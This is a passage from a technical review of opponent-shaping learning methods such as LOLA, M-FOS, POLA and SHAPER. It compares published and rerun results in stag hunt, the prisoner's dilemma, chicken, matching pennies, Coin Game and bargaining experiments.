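M-FOS has a longer horizon than LOLA, so it can accept low payoffs for longer in return for higher ones later. Against a naive learner in the one-shot game, it only needs to hunt stag every time, because the learner's best reply is then stag and its gradient moves it toward stag. With log-odds parameters, a step size of 1 and a start at even odds, the learner's probability of hunting stag passes 0.75 after about five updates. M-FOS would average a payoff of about 3.8 over 100 games, compared with 3 from hunting hare throughout.

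A shaper gains by switching policies once its opponent has adapted in matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma, but not in stag hunt, where a player whose partner hunts stag lowers its payoff by 1 if it switches to hare. The weakness of fixed policies that Khan and colleagues describe is harmless here, since the best reply to constant stag hunting is to hunt stag, which is what the shaper wants.

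The payoffs also show why a gain for the shaper need not cost the learner. Let $s$ be the share of rounds in which both hunt stag, $a$ the share in which only the shaper does, and $b$ the share in which only the learner does. The average payoffs are

$$V^1 = 3 + s - 3a, \qquad V^2 = 3 + s - 3b.$$

The shaper can get more than 3 only through joint stag, which also benefits the learner. When the learner hunts stag alone, it loses, but the shaper gets 3, the same as from joint hare. The shaper therefore gains nothing by hurting the learner, though a badly trained shaper can still do so.

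Advantage Alignment should help less. In the one-shot game it learns like a naive learner, so its threshold stays at 0.75. For the repeated game, suppose both players hunt stag half the time whatever has happened, with the weight of 0.3 and discount factor of 0.9 from the prisoner's dilemma experiment. In the second round, stag has an advantage of −0.5 for the player who chooses it and +1 for the partner. After joint stag in the first round, the correction is +0.36 and the total is −0.14. After a round in which the player hunted stag alone, the correction is −0.61 and the total is −1.11. Advantage Alignment would still move towards hare in every situation, though more slowly after joint stag.

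These corrections average to zero over the possible first rounds. Advantage Alignment therefore makes stag hunting more dependent on past success, whereas LOLA's shaping term adds a steady push towards stag. If both players start at 0.6 instead, the total after joint stag becomes positive, and they learn to repeat a success. That might make a first attempt at stag more attractive, but calculating a single update doesn't show whether the pair would end up hunting stag.

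### Three experiments

Few published tests of learning-aware methods use stag hunt, and those that do differ in their payoffs and number of players. The closest to a direct test is a tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In its iterated stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the one hunting hare gets 3. Each pairing played 128 "lifetimes", each a sequence of 50 matches of 20 rounds. The naive learner took an exact gradient step after every match. LOLA and POLA had to infer their opponent's policy from its moves, while M-FOS could read it directly.

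The other methods tested were SHAPER, a simplified M-FOS with a single recurrent network; Reciprocator, which adds a reward tied to the opponent's returns; and DUOS, Lee and colleagues' own method. DUOS learns an update rule by trial and error, and in this game it used a rule it had learned on the prisoner's dilemma.

| Rule | Its payoff per round against a naive learner | Naive learner's payoff |
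|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | 3.93 | 3.94 |
| SHAPER | 3.82 | 3.85 |
| POLA | 3.76 | 3.75 |
| LOLA | 3.74 | 3.73 |
| DUOS | 3.36 | 2.49 |
| Reciprocator | 1.92 | 2.26 |

The first four rules came close to constant joint stag and split the payoff almost equally with the naive learner. These averages include the early matches, before the pair had learned to coordinate.

Whether these are mutual gains depends on what two naive learners earn when paired with each other. Lee and colleagues report this only on a normalised scale, where the worst entrant scores 0 and the best scores 1. Naive pairs scored 0.101, and two copies of DUOS scored 0.883, which corresponds to 3.80 per round. If the best pair, two copies of SHAPER, earned between 3.94 and 4 per round, naive pairs earned about 2.5 to 2.9. On this estimate, M-FOS, SHAPER, POLA and LOLA each raised both players' payoffs by roughly 1.

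DUOS earned more than each opponent it played in the tournament, but finished fifth of seven with an average of 3.42, against 3.67 for M-FOS. The payoff gap between DUOS and the naive learner implies that the learner hunted stag alone in at least 29% of rounds. DUOS had learned to take advantage of a cooperating partner when it was trained on the prisoner's dilemma, and doing the same in stag hunt lowers its own payoff. When Lee and colleagues trained it on stag hunt instead, its average rose by 0.25.

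This tournament does not test Advantage Alignment. Lee and colleagues found no released code for its prisoner's dilemma experiment, so they rebuilt the method. They excluded it because their version failed to reproduce the published policy in all six runs, though the fault could lie in their reconstruction.

A second experiment, in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested LOLA on a much harder stag hunt. The payoffs were 4 for joint stag, −10 for hunting stag alone, 3 for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, and 1 for joint hare. Hunting stag is better than hunting hare only if the partner hunts stag more than 11 times in 12. Over 100 runs, pairs using LOLA, SOS and Competitive Gradient Descent all averaged 0.90 per player, close to the joint-hare payoff of 1.

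The shaping term is positive in this game too, so it probably failed to help because it was too small. Qiao and colleagues give 0.1 as an example of their learning rate. If the policies were log-odds and the look-ahead rate was also 0.1, LOLA would lower the threshold only from 0.917 to about 0.908. Almost no pair of random starting policies would be above either value. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, LOLA's look-ahead rate was equivalent to 25 on payoffs per step, and the game was repeated, so the players could respond to each other's moves.

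Qiao and colleagues' own method, PBOS, got pairs to 3.99 each by changing the agents' objectives. Each agent maximises its own payoff plus a weight times the other's, and it adjusts the weight as it learns. The weights rose to about 9.3. Any weight above 5.5 makes stag the better choice under the altered objective, even if the partner is certain to hunt hare, so the coordination problem disappears. This result depends on both agents using PBOS. Against LOLA, SOS or Competitive Gradient Descent, the weight turned negative and both players ended up hunting hare.

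Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, tested SHAPER and LOLA on a stag hunt with three to five players and episodes of 100 rounds. In their version, unlike the two-player game, a player can do better by staying out while the others hunt. With three players, a hunt succeeds if at least two take part. Everyone then receives 2 for each hunter, including a player who stayed out, and each hunter loses 3. If two players hunt, they earn 1 each and the third earns 4. Joining would earn the third player only 3, so joint stag is not an equilibrium.

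Two SHAPER agents and a naive learner coordinated in the three-player game, with one SHAPER agent hunting and the other staying out. Coordination failed when there were more players or more SHAPER agents. Each hunter still earns more than the 0 it would get if nobody hunted, so everyone gains, though unequally. But the free-riding makes the game partly resemble chicken, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary stag hunt.

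Language-model agents have also played an iterated stag hunt, in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025).

### What the missing game hides

The five original papers did not include stag hunt, which limits how far their results generalise. In the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken, a shaper's best outcome comes at its opponent's expense, so those games alone make M-FOS look like a method for exploiting learners. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS earned 3.88 per round in the prisoner's dilemma and the naive learner earned 1.08, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3. In stag hunt the two earned the same. M-FOS was trained to increase its own return in both games, and the payoffs determined whether this hurt its opponent.

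The omission also hides a way shapers can fail. To cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players must make cooperation worthwhile for each other and trust each other to cooperate. Stag hunt isolates the trust problem. In Qiao and colleagues' experiments, LOLA and SOS pairs reached full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but settled on hare in stag hunt.

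## Where shaping creates, transfers or destroys payoff

Shaping creates payoff when the two agents together earn more than two naive learners would, and destroys it when they earn less. If the shaper gains about as much as the other agent loses, shaping only transfers payoff.

The table below sorts the scores from Lu and colleagues' tournament in this way, after subtracting what two naive learners earned (−1.98 each in the prisoner's dilemma and 0 in the other two games).

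| Game | Shaper | Other agent | Shaper's change | Other agent's change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | LOLA | naive | +0.68 | +0.46 | +1.14 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | M-FOS | naive | +1.47 | −0.16 | +1.31 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | M-FOS | LOLA | +1.25 | −0.11 | +1.14 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | LOLA | LOLA | +0.89 | +0.89 | +1.78 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | M-FOS | M-FOS | +0.97 | +0.97 | +1.94 |
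| Matching pennies | LOLA | naive | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Matching pennies | M-FOS | naive | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Matching pennies | M-FOS | LOLA | +0.19 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Chicken | LOLA | naive | +0.94 | −0.97 | −0.03 |
| Chicken | M-FOS | naive | +0.97 | −1.03 | −0.06 |
| Chicken | M-FOS | LOLA | −0.94 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| Chicken | LOLA | LOLA | −85.96 | −85.96 | −171.92 |
| Chicken | M-FOS | M-FOS | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

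The choice of baseline matters most for M-FOS against LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma. The pair earns 1.14 more in total than two naive learners, but 0.64 less than two LOLA players, who cooperate and earn −1.09 each. If one of those LOLA players switches to M-FOS, it gains 0.36 by exploiting the other, which loses 1.00.

The table leaves out M-MAML, the baseline Lu and colleagues built. Cooijmans and colleagues noticed that Lu and colleagues trained M-MAML as player 1 and then also used it as player 2. The two players have opposite aims in matching pennies, so a policy that wins as one loses as the other, and the M-MAML scores quoted earlier for that game are unreliable. Cooijmans and colleagues call all the M-MAML results meaningless, but by their own argument the error does no harm in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, where the players are interchangeable.

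### Cooperation rates behind the gains

Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, so if $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the discounted shares of rounds in which the players cooperate, their payoffs per step are

$$V^1 = -2 - c_1 + 2c_2, \qquad V^2 = -2 - c_2 + 2c_1.$$

The agents' total payoff is $-4 + c_1 + c_2$, so the payoff created depends only on how much they cooperate between them. The difference between their payoffs is $3(c_2 - c_1)$, so the agent that cooperates less gets more. The other agent does better than under mutual defection only if the shaper cooperates more than half as often as that agent does.

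Two reported scores are enough to solve for both rates. The table separates M-FOS trained with PPO from M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm.

| Match | Shaper cooperates | Other agent cooperates | Other agent's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, naive | 55% | 63% | +0.46 |
| M-FOS (genetic algorithm), naive | 63% | 94% | +0.29 |
| M-FOS (PPO), naive | 40% | 95% | −0.16 |
| M-FOS (PPO), LOLA | 98% | 97% | +0.96 |
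| M-FOS (genetic algorithm), LOLA | 36% | 82% | −0.11 |

M-FOS gets a naive learner to cooperate far more often than LOLA does, so the total payoff is higher even though the learner ends up worse off. The learner cooperates about 95% of the time under both training methods, but how often M-FOS cooperates in return differs between them, and this determines whether both players gain or only M-FOS does.

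Lu and colleagues' main table gives the better M-FOS score for each opponent. Against the naive learner that score is PPO's, and against LOLA it is the genetic algorithm's. Both are one-sided results, and the mutual gains appear only in the appendix. Someone who read only the main table would conclude that M-FOS always exploits these two opponents, but the appendix supports only the weaker claim that it can exploit them.

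### A rerun with the original code

Cooijmans and colleagues repeated the tournament while testing their own algorithm, MeVa. Their first results did not match the published ones, so they trained 30 M-FOS models with Lu and colleagues' code and settings and played 4,096 matches with each. For the matches without M-FOS, they trained 1,024 pairs of policies for 300 updates instead of 100.

Each cell below gives the change from baseline in the shaper's payoff, then in the other agent's. In the prisoner's dilemma, the baseline is the payoff of each study's own naive pair (−1.98 and −1.99). In the other games it is 0, although Cooijmans and colleagues measured −0.05 for naive pairs in chicken, a difference too small to matter here.

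| Match | Lu and colleagues | Cooijmans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: LOLA, naive | +0.68, +0.46 | +0.63, +0.61 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: M-FOS, naive | +1.47, −0.16 | +1.43, −0.03 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: M-FOS, LOLA | +1.25, −0.11 | +0.97, +0.97 |
| Matching pennies: M-FOS, naive | +0.20, −0.20 | +0.20, −0.20 |
| Matching pennies: M-FOS, LOLA | +0.19, −0.19 | +0.19, −0.19 |
| Chicken: LOLA, naive | +0.94, −0.97 | +0.38, −0.40 |
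| Chicken: M-FOS, naive | +0.97, −1.03 | +0.97, −1.03 |
| Chicken: M-FOS, LOLA | −0.94, +0.87 | −1.16, +0.79 |
| Chicken: LOLA, LOLA | −85.96 each | −1.64 each |

The matching pennies results agree to two decimal places, and LOLA's mutual gain with a naive learner replicates well. In the earlier experiment by Foerster and colleagues, the gains were 0.71 and 0.45.

When Cooijmans and colleagues reran M-FOS against LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS didn't exploit LOLA. The two agents cooperated and earned −1.02 each, almost exactly what Lu and colleagues found with PPO. The rerun also used the PPO batch size of 4,096 matches, so it probably didn't use the genetic algorithm. The exploitation may well be real, but only one set of runs shows it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* still credits M-FOS with outperforming LOLA-based agents in this game.

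The naive learner's loss to M-FOS is also less certain than it looked. In the rerun the learner earned −2.02 with a standard error of 0.06, so its loss of 0.03 could easily be zero. Cooijmans and colleagues still take the score as evidence that M-FOS pushes the learner below −2. Lee and colleagues found a clearer loss when they checked their copy of M-FOS on the original payoffs, with the learner earning about −2.17 and M-FOS about −0.47 in both training runs. M-FOS's gain of 1.4 to 1.5 is well established, but the learner's loss is somewhere between 0 and 0.2.

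In matches run by Cooijmans and colleagues, two LOLA learners crashed in roughly 1.6% of rounds of chicken, compared with 86% in the original tournament. They still earned less than naive pairs, as in the original. The matches used a learning rate 25 times smaller than the original, to allow for the large payoffs, and this may explain much of the difference. Cooijmans and colleagues also describe LOLA in its exact form, which Willi and colleagues found not to crash. LOLA earned less against naive learners too, about 0.4 instead of nearly 1. Lowering LOLA's learning rate to reduce crashes therefore reduces what it can extract from naive learners.

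The earlier inference that Lu and colleagues played chicken as a one-shot game may be wrong. Cooijmans and colleagues, who reran the M-FOS code, describe it as a repeated game with memory-one policies and a discount factor of 0.96, like the other two games. If their description is right, the one-shot calculations apply to a simplified version of Lu and colleagues' experiment. The scores are payoffs per step either way.

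### A new tournament that includes POLA

The tournament of Lee and colleagues, described earlier for stag hunt, covers all four games. Its prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 0, −1, −2 and −3. In its chicken, two drivers who swerve get 3 each, a driver who goes straight against one who swerves gets 4 while the other gets 1, and both get 0 in a crash. Because the payoffs differ, only the signs of the results can be compared with the earlier tables.

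The normalised scores imply that naive pairs earned about 1.1 per round in the prisoner's dilemma and 2.5 in chicken. The changes below are calculated from these estimates, with the shaper's listed first and the naive learner's second.

| Shaper | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | +1.8, +1.5 | −0.02, +0.02 | +0.7, −0.2 |
| POLA | +2.7, +0.2 | 0.00, 0.00 | +1.4, −1.5 |
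| M-FOS | +2.8, 0.0 | +0.47, −0.47 | +1.4, −1.5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA again raises both players' payoffs, while M-FOS again takes nearly all of the gain and leaves the learner's payoff about where it started. M-FOS again wins in matching pennies, and all three rules gain at the learner's expense in chicken.

Lu and colleagues didn't include POLA, so its results here are new. In the prisoner's dilemma, POLA behaves much more like M-FOS than like LOLA. It earned 3.75 per round while its naive partner earned 1.26, although Zhao and colleagues had presented it mainly as a more reliable way to reach reciprocity.

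### The game's payoffs

Who gains from shaping could depend on the game's payoffs, how far ahead the shaper looks, and whether the other agent also shapes. The effect of the payoffs is clearest when only the game changes. When M-FOS plays a naive learner, the learner loses 0.16 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.20 in matching pennies and 1.03 in chicken. In the stag hunt of Lee and colleagues, the learner gains about 1.

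The payoffs also limit how much shaping can raise the total. In matching pennies and chicken, naive learners already reach the highest possible total, so no pairing can improve on it. In chicken, however, the total can fall by as much as 200. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total can rise by 1.96 above the naive learners' baseline, and the pairings in the first table achieved between 58% (LOLA with a naive learner) and 99% (two M-FOS agents) of that gain.

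But the payoffs don't determine how the two agents divide what they create. In the prisoner's dilemma, the change in the other agent's payoff ranges from −0.16 to +0.97, so something about the agents must account for the difference.

### The shaper's horizon

Replacing LOLA with M-FOS extends the shaper's horizon from one learning step to 100. Against a naive learner, this raises the shaper's gain from 0.68 to 1.47 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 0.02 to 0.20 in matching pennies. It makes almost no difference in chicken, where one update decides the outcome.

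These comparisons don't isolate the horizon, because M-FOS also practises against its opponent before the match and LOLA doesn't. Two results suggest that the horizon matters less for the division of the gains than the first table implies:

- Both versions of M-FOS look 100 steps ahead, but the one trained with the genetic algorithm leaves the naive learner better off than before, and the one trained with PPO leaves it worse off.
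- POLA, which imagines a single learning step by its opponent, took nearly as much from the naive learner as M-FOS did in the tournament of Lee and colleagues.

Cooijmans and colleagues ran a cleaner test on the Logistic Game, in which each player controls one number. The game has two stable points, A and B. Both players prefer B, but neither can move the game from A to B alone, so the problem is close to stag hunt. MeVa's meta-discount rate controls how much weight it gives to later learning steps.

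Naive learners went to whichever point was nearer. LOLA reached B from slightly more starting points, and raising its look-ahead rate hardly helped. COLA did considerably better, but overshot B at higher look-ahead rates. With a meta-discount rate above 0.9, MeVa reached B from every starting point in the area tested. In this game a longer horizon benefits both players.

The same algorithm earned −0.55 in the prisoner's dilemma and left its naive partner at −2.00. A longer horizon seems to make a shaper better at reaching the outcome that gives it the highest payoff. That outcome is also good for the partner in the Logistic Game and stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma it requires a partner who cooperates for little return.

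### A partner that also shapes

In Lu and colleagues' tournament, adding a second shaper raised payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma but lowered them in chicken. LOLA pairs earned more in the prisoner's dilemma than LOLA and a naive learner did, but lost 86 each in chicken. M-FOS pairs cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and avoided crashes in chicken.

Lee and colleagues report much less favourable results for pairs of shapers, particularly when the two use different rules. These are the payoffs per round, with the first-named rule's payoff first.

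| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, LOLA | 1.66, 1.53 | 0.38, 0.11 |
| M-FOS, POLA | 1.43, 1.36 | 0.15, 0.09 |
| LOLA, POLA | 1.34, 1.39 | 0.40, 0.51 |
| LOLA, naive (for comparison) | 2.90, 2.60 | 3.18, 2.34 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the mixed pairs of shapers earned little more than the payoff of 1 each player gets from mutual defection, and LOLA did far better with a naive learner than with either of the other shapers. In chicken, all three pairs crashed most of the time. The agents had no chance to adapt to one another before the tournament, and under each rule an agent had reason to expect its opponent to yield.

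A shaper's training opponents explain part of this. The M-FOS agents in the tournament had trained only against naive learners. When two of them met in the prisoner's dilemma, their normalised score was 0.005 out of 1, close to the worst of any entrant. Lee and colleagues also trained M-FOS with the schedule that gradually replaces naive partners with other M-FOS agents, and those pairs earned 2.99 out of 3. Fung and colleagues describe M-FOS as two different algorithms, one trained against naive learners, which commonly exploits them, and one trained in meta-self-play, which learns to reciprocate.

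When both agents shape, the outcome also depends on the partners they trained with. Two shapers that learned against naive partners may each hold out for a concession that the other never learned to make.

### One rule, several kinds of partner

LOLA needs no training before a match, so it uses the same learning rule in every row of the first table. It still produces mutual gains, a one-sided gain or repeated crashes, depending on the game and the partner.

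DUOS, the method of Lee and colleagues, is another example. Its update rule is a neural network whose weights stay fixed during a match. In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS earned 3.96 per round against a naive learner, which got 0.90, and 2.93 against a copy of itself. By the end of their match, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds.

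Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches against the naive learner with DUOS playing its final policy from the first match. The learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its cooperation in the original matches came from how DUOS's policy changed over time, not from the final policy alone.

DUOS's cooperation with copies can be explained more simply by its training reward than by shaping. It played itself in 40% of its training matches, where each copy received the average of the two payoffs. Under that reward, mutual cooperation is best for both copies, so neither gains by exploiting the other. A purely selfish training objective might not have led to the same result.

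Whether a shaper is cooperative or exploitative therefore depends on the game, the partner and sometimes the training objective. An experiment can test the claim that M-FOS exploits naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, but not the general claim that M-FOS is exploitative, because the same method helps its partner in stag hunt and cooperates with a copy of itself trained in the right way.

### Starting policies and matches nobody has played

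Even for a specific game and partner, the result can depend on how the match begins. In chicken, M-FOS loses to LOLA from a random start but beats it when M-FOS chooses its own first policy. The total payoff is lower in the second case, −1.0 instead of −0.07, because that opening involves an early risk of crashing.

Most experiments draw the starting policies at random from the same distribution, which makes their results comparable but covers only one kind of starting point. An agent that has learned something before it meets a shaper may start far from these policies. For example, a naive learner that starts near tit-for-tat can cooperate without a shaper, so comparing against the −1.98 baseline would exaggerate what a shaper adds.

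Results for several pairings are still missing. The table of Lu and colleagues does not include COLA, POLA or Advantage Alignment, and only POLA has since played in a comparable tournament. Lee and colleagues excluded both Advantage Alignment and its predecessor, LOQA. LOQA passed their reproduction check in one of three runs with the settings from its paper and in none of three with those from its released code.

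Some researchers have declined to run such matches on principle. *Best Response Shaping* (2024), which introduced a shaper that trains against an approximate best reply to itself, leaves out M-FOS because it "changes the game" and so isn't comparable. Cooijmans and colleagues didn't play MeVa against M-FOS because the two would have to train together, and they saw no clearly fair way to do that. When both agents train against each other before a match, the score depends on how much training each one gets and which adapts last.

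COLA avoids this problem because its networks learn from the payoff functions alone, without a practice partner. A match between COLA and a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma would take little compute, but its result is hard to predict. COLA's update assumes that its partner uses the matching consistent update, so it would mispredict a naive learner's update, which LOLA would predict correctly.

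## From matrix games to larger environments and language models

Matrix games make opponent shaping easier. A formula gives each player's exact return, so learners don't have to estimate it from sampled games. Five probabilities describe a policy, and the shaper can usually read its opponent's policy or payoffs directly. With only two players, a reward or punishment always reaches the intended player. The payoffs never change, and each move is plainly cooperative or not. Experiments in larger environments remove these conditions, often several at once, and some of the earlier findings no longer hold.

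### Policies that remember the whole game

A recurrent network processes a game round by round and keeps a running summary, so its policy can depend on the entire history. With a five-entry table, LOLA can make an agent less forgiving after a defection without changing how it responds to cooperation. A recurrent network uses the same weights for every history, so one update usually changes both responses, as it did in the transformed table that led LOLA to learn nearly the reverse of tit-for-tat.

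Zhao and colleagues compared LOLA and POLA with recurrent networks in the 50-round prisoner's dilemma. They had to estimate returns from sampled games, so they used POLA-DiCE, a version of POLA that uses DiCE, a technique for estimating first and higher derivatives from samples with ordinary automatic differentiation. POLA-DiCE takes a fixed number of penalised steps for the imagined opponent, then differentiates through all of them to update the shaper. Across their tests with neural networks, POLA agents learned to reciprocate significantly more often than LOLA agents, even when they had to infer each other's policies from play. Agents with larger policies can therefore still learn to reciprocate, but they no longer do so reliably with LOLA.

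Sampling also weakens POLA's penalty on large policy changes, because POLA-DiCE averages the penalty only over the situations that came up in the sampled games. Two agents that nearly always cooperate rarely see a defection, so the penalty does little to preserve how they respond to defection, and they could gradually stop retaliating.

Because the agents trained alongside copies of themselves, the experiment doesn't show whether a full-history POLA agent would take most of the gains from a naive learner, as POLA did in Lee and colleagues' tournament.

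### Sampled returns in the same small games

Khan and colleagues kept the matrix games but replaced exact returns with returns sampled from finite-length games. Their naive learner used a tabular policy trained with PPO. They compared M-FOS with their own method, SHAPER, and with the Good Shepherd, which plays one fixed, memoryless policy throughout a meta-episode.

In the prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER earned −0.1 per step and the learner −2.8. M-FOS earned −0.6 and the learner −2.3. By the cooperation formula from the previous section, SHAPER cooperated in about 10% of rounds and the learner in nearly all. The shapers thus still gained at the learner's expense without exact returns, and the learner lost much more than in the original M-FOS tournament. PPO limits how far a policy can move in one update, which may have given the shapers more time to exploit the learner.

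The Good Shepherd earned −1.0 and the learner earned −1.3, a mutual gain. Its fixed policy had to make cooperation worthwhile, because it couldn't switch to defection once the learner began to cooperate. In matching pennies it earned 0, against 0.9 for SHAPER and 0.8 for M-FOS. This supports the earlier argument that a shaper must change its policy during the match to win a zero-sum game.

Khan and colleagues also ran a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner stopped updating after two episodes. SHAPER used its memory to detect the change and then always defected, which suited the frozen policy. It scored −0.8, compared with −1.25 for a copy whose memory was erased between episodes.

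### The Coin Game

In the Coin Game, two agents move around a small grid and collect coins in two colours, one for each agent. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses points. Cooperating means leaving the other agent's coins alone, which takes a series of moves instead of one choice.

The rules differ between papers. Khan and colleagues always keep a coin of each colour on the grid, and an agent loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour. Duque and colleagues used a 3×3 grid where one coin appears at a time and the penalty is 3. If two agents each collected 10 coins regardless of colour, each would score 0 under the first penalty and −5 under the second, so scores from different papers aren't comparable.

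Foerster and colleagues reported that LOLA agents learned to pick up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, while naive learners took both colours equally. Later experiments did not reliably reproduce this result. LOLA is unreliable with neural-network policies, which the Coin Game requires.

Lu and colleagues matched M-FOS against a PPO learner, and M-FOS scored 44.26 while the learner scored −24.62. Two PPO learners scored 4.25 each, and two M-FOS agents that trained together scored 20.56 each. As in the prisoner's dilemma, only M-FOS gained against a naive learner, and both agents gained in self-play. But relative to the scores of two PPO learners, the naive learner lost 29 points while M-FOS gained 40, whereas in the matrix game its loss was about a tenth of M-FOS's gain.

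Khan and colleagues later ran their own version and two larger gridworlds. Scores are per episode, with the shaper's first and the naive learner's second.

| Rule | Coin Game | Prisoner's dilemma in the Matrix | Matching pennies in the Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 | 0.14, −0.14 |
| M-FOS (evolution strategies) | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 | 0.11, −0.11 |
| M-FOS (PPO) | 0.94, −0.23 | 7.42, 7.28 | 0.04, −0.04 |
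| Good Shepherd | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Two naive learners | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 | −0.10, 0.10 |

Evolution strategies are a gradient-free method, like the genetic algorithm in the original M-FOS experiments. Trained with evolution strategies, M-FOS raised both players' scores in the Coin Game, by 2.7 for itself and 2.0 for the learner, which contradicts the lopsided result of Lu and colleagues. The two groups used different training set-ups, so the training method is only one possible cause of the difference. But the matrix-game results show that the training method can determine whether M-FOS shares its gains.

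With a penalty of 2, the total payoff equals own-colour pickups minus other-colour pickups. M-FOS and its learner reached a total of 5.40, while SHAPER and its learner reached 1.28, not much more than the 0.73 of two naive learners. SHAPER's gain in the Coin Game is therefore mostly a transfer from the learner. By contrast, SHAPER's exploitation in the matrix version of the prisoner's dilemma raised the total by more than 1 per step.

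### Why the Coin Game is a weak test

An agent can win the Coin Game by being a better player. A meta-trained shaper has practised on the grid many times, while each new opponent starts without knowing how to reach a coin. Khan and colleagues found that a shaper could hold back a beginner's learning just by collecting every coin first. The learner then scores low, but not because the shaper has taught it to cooperate. Some of the PPO learner's −24.62 against M-FOS may have the same cause. They suggest checking that new learners can still learn against an experienced naive agent. In their version of the game, new learners did this better when each agent saw the grid from its own position.

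The grid also shows some of the agents' earlier moves. If both agents and a coin are on the same square, the agents have almost certainly just gone for the same coin, so one of them was taking the other's. A policy without memory can therefore still punish defection. This probably explains why the Good Shepherd did as well as SHAPER in the Coin Game but won nothing in matching pennies.

SHAPER showed signs of steering its opponent, however. Early in a match, it was more likely to start with its own coin if the learner had already taken its own (25%) than if neither had collected anything (15%). Later, it took more of the learner's coins while the learner left SHAPER's alone, but it still took its own coin about a quarter of the time in that situation. If SHAPER had never rewarded the learner, the learner would probably have learned to defect.

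Duque and colleagues ran a Coin Game league with LOQA, POLA, M-FOS, Advantage Alignment and fixed policies, pairing 10 trained copies of each agent with 10 of every other for 50 episodes of 16 steps. Advantage Alignment did about as well as LOQA. It cooperated with copies of itself and with an agent that always cooperates, and an agent that always defects couldn't exploit it. The policies were frozen, so the league didn't test whether Advantage Alignment can shape a new learner.

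### The same payoffs in a larger world

The "in the Matrix" games embed a matrix game in a larger gridworld. Each agent sees only part of the grid and collects Cooperate and Defect coins. When one agent fires a beam at another that already holds a coin, both receive matrix-game payoffs, and the mix of coins each agent holds determines its strategy. For example, an agent with one Cooperate coin and three Defect coins cooperates with probability 25%.

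In the prisoner's dilemma version, every shaper raised both players' scores above those of two naive learners, and M-FOS trained with evolution strategies scored less than the naive learner it played against. The shaper's one-sided gain from the small game therefore disappeared here. It remained in matching pennies, where any gain is one-sided because the game is zero-sum. PPO had been the better way to train M-FOS against naive learners in the original matrix games, but it barely worked in these longer games.

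SHAPER also influenced its opponent in a way that no matrix game allows. In the first 20 episodes it picked up nearly all the coins, especially Defect coins, so the learner could collect little except Cooperate coins. The learner's rewards then came from cooperative play, which reinforced that behaviour. Later, about 40% of SHAPER's coins and 60% of the learner's were Cooperate coins, compared with 10% for two naive learners. The pair also collected more coins, so their higher scores could partly reflect more frequent interactions rather than cooperation.

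When Khan and colleagues matched shapers trained only against naive learners, the results depended on the pairing. Two SHAPER agents scored 16.5 each and two M-FOS agents 16.3. SHAPER earned 7.3 against M-FOS, which earned 5.1, about as much as naive learners earn together. Both agents scored below 2 when M-FOS met the Good Shepherd, and two Good Shepherds earned nothing. The poor results between different shapers in the matrix games partly carry over. However, two M-FOS agents trained against naive learners did well here, unlike in Lee and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tournament.

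### How practice grows with the size of the game

Fung and colleagues worked out how many practice opponents M-FOS might need as the game grows. They replaced its network with a table and divided the space of possible policies into cells. They used R-MAX, a learning algorithm that assigns the highest possible reward to every rarely tried option, so the agent explores until it has tried each one often enough.

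If an inner game has $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $n$ players, and $\lambda$ is the width of a cell, the number of meta-states is at most

$$\left(\frac{2\sqrt{n|S||A|}}{\lambda}+1\right)^{n|S||A|}.$$

The memory-one prisoner's dilemma has five states, two actions and two players. Even with the very coarse width $\lambda=1$, the formula gives about $9\times10^{19}$ meta-states, and a similar formula gives about $4\times10^{8}$ policies for the shaper to choose from. The bound on practice is proportional to the number of policies times the square of the number of meta-states. Each extra player raises the exponent.

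This bound is a worst-case guarantee for a table, not an estimate of how much practice M-FOS needs. A network can apply what it learns from one policy to similar policies, and M-FOS learned to shape in this game with far less practice. Still, the bound explains why success in a five-parameter game is weak evidence about larger ones.

For the version of M-FOS that takes past moves as input, the number of meta-states is at most $(|S||A|)^{nh}$, where $h$ is the length of the history. Fung and colleagues tested this version in one-shot matching pennies, where the bound on the training needed grows 16-fold with each extra step of history. Learning times grew at roughly that rate across histories of two, three and four steps. They averaged over only three runs and limited the shaper to choosing heads or tails. The version that takes whole policies as input needed a table too large for memory even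 in this game.

### Bargaining with Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues simplified a bargaining game, the Negotiation Game, so that the agents decide simultaneously in each round. Two agents divide items that are worth 5 to one of them and 1 to the other. Each agent asks for between 0 and 5 units of each item. An agent with value $v_a$ that asks for $p_a$ while the other asks for $p_o$ receives

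$$\frac{p_a v_a}{\max(5,\; p_a+p_o)}.$$

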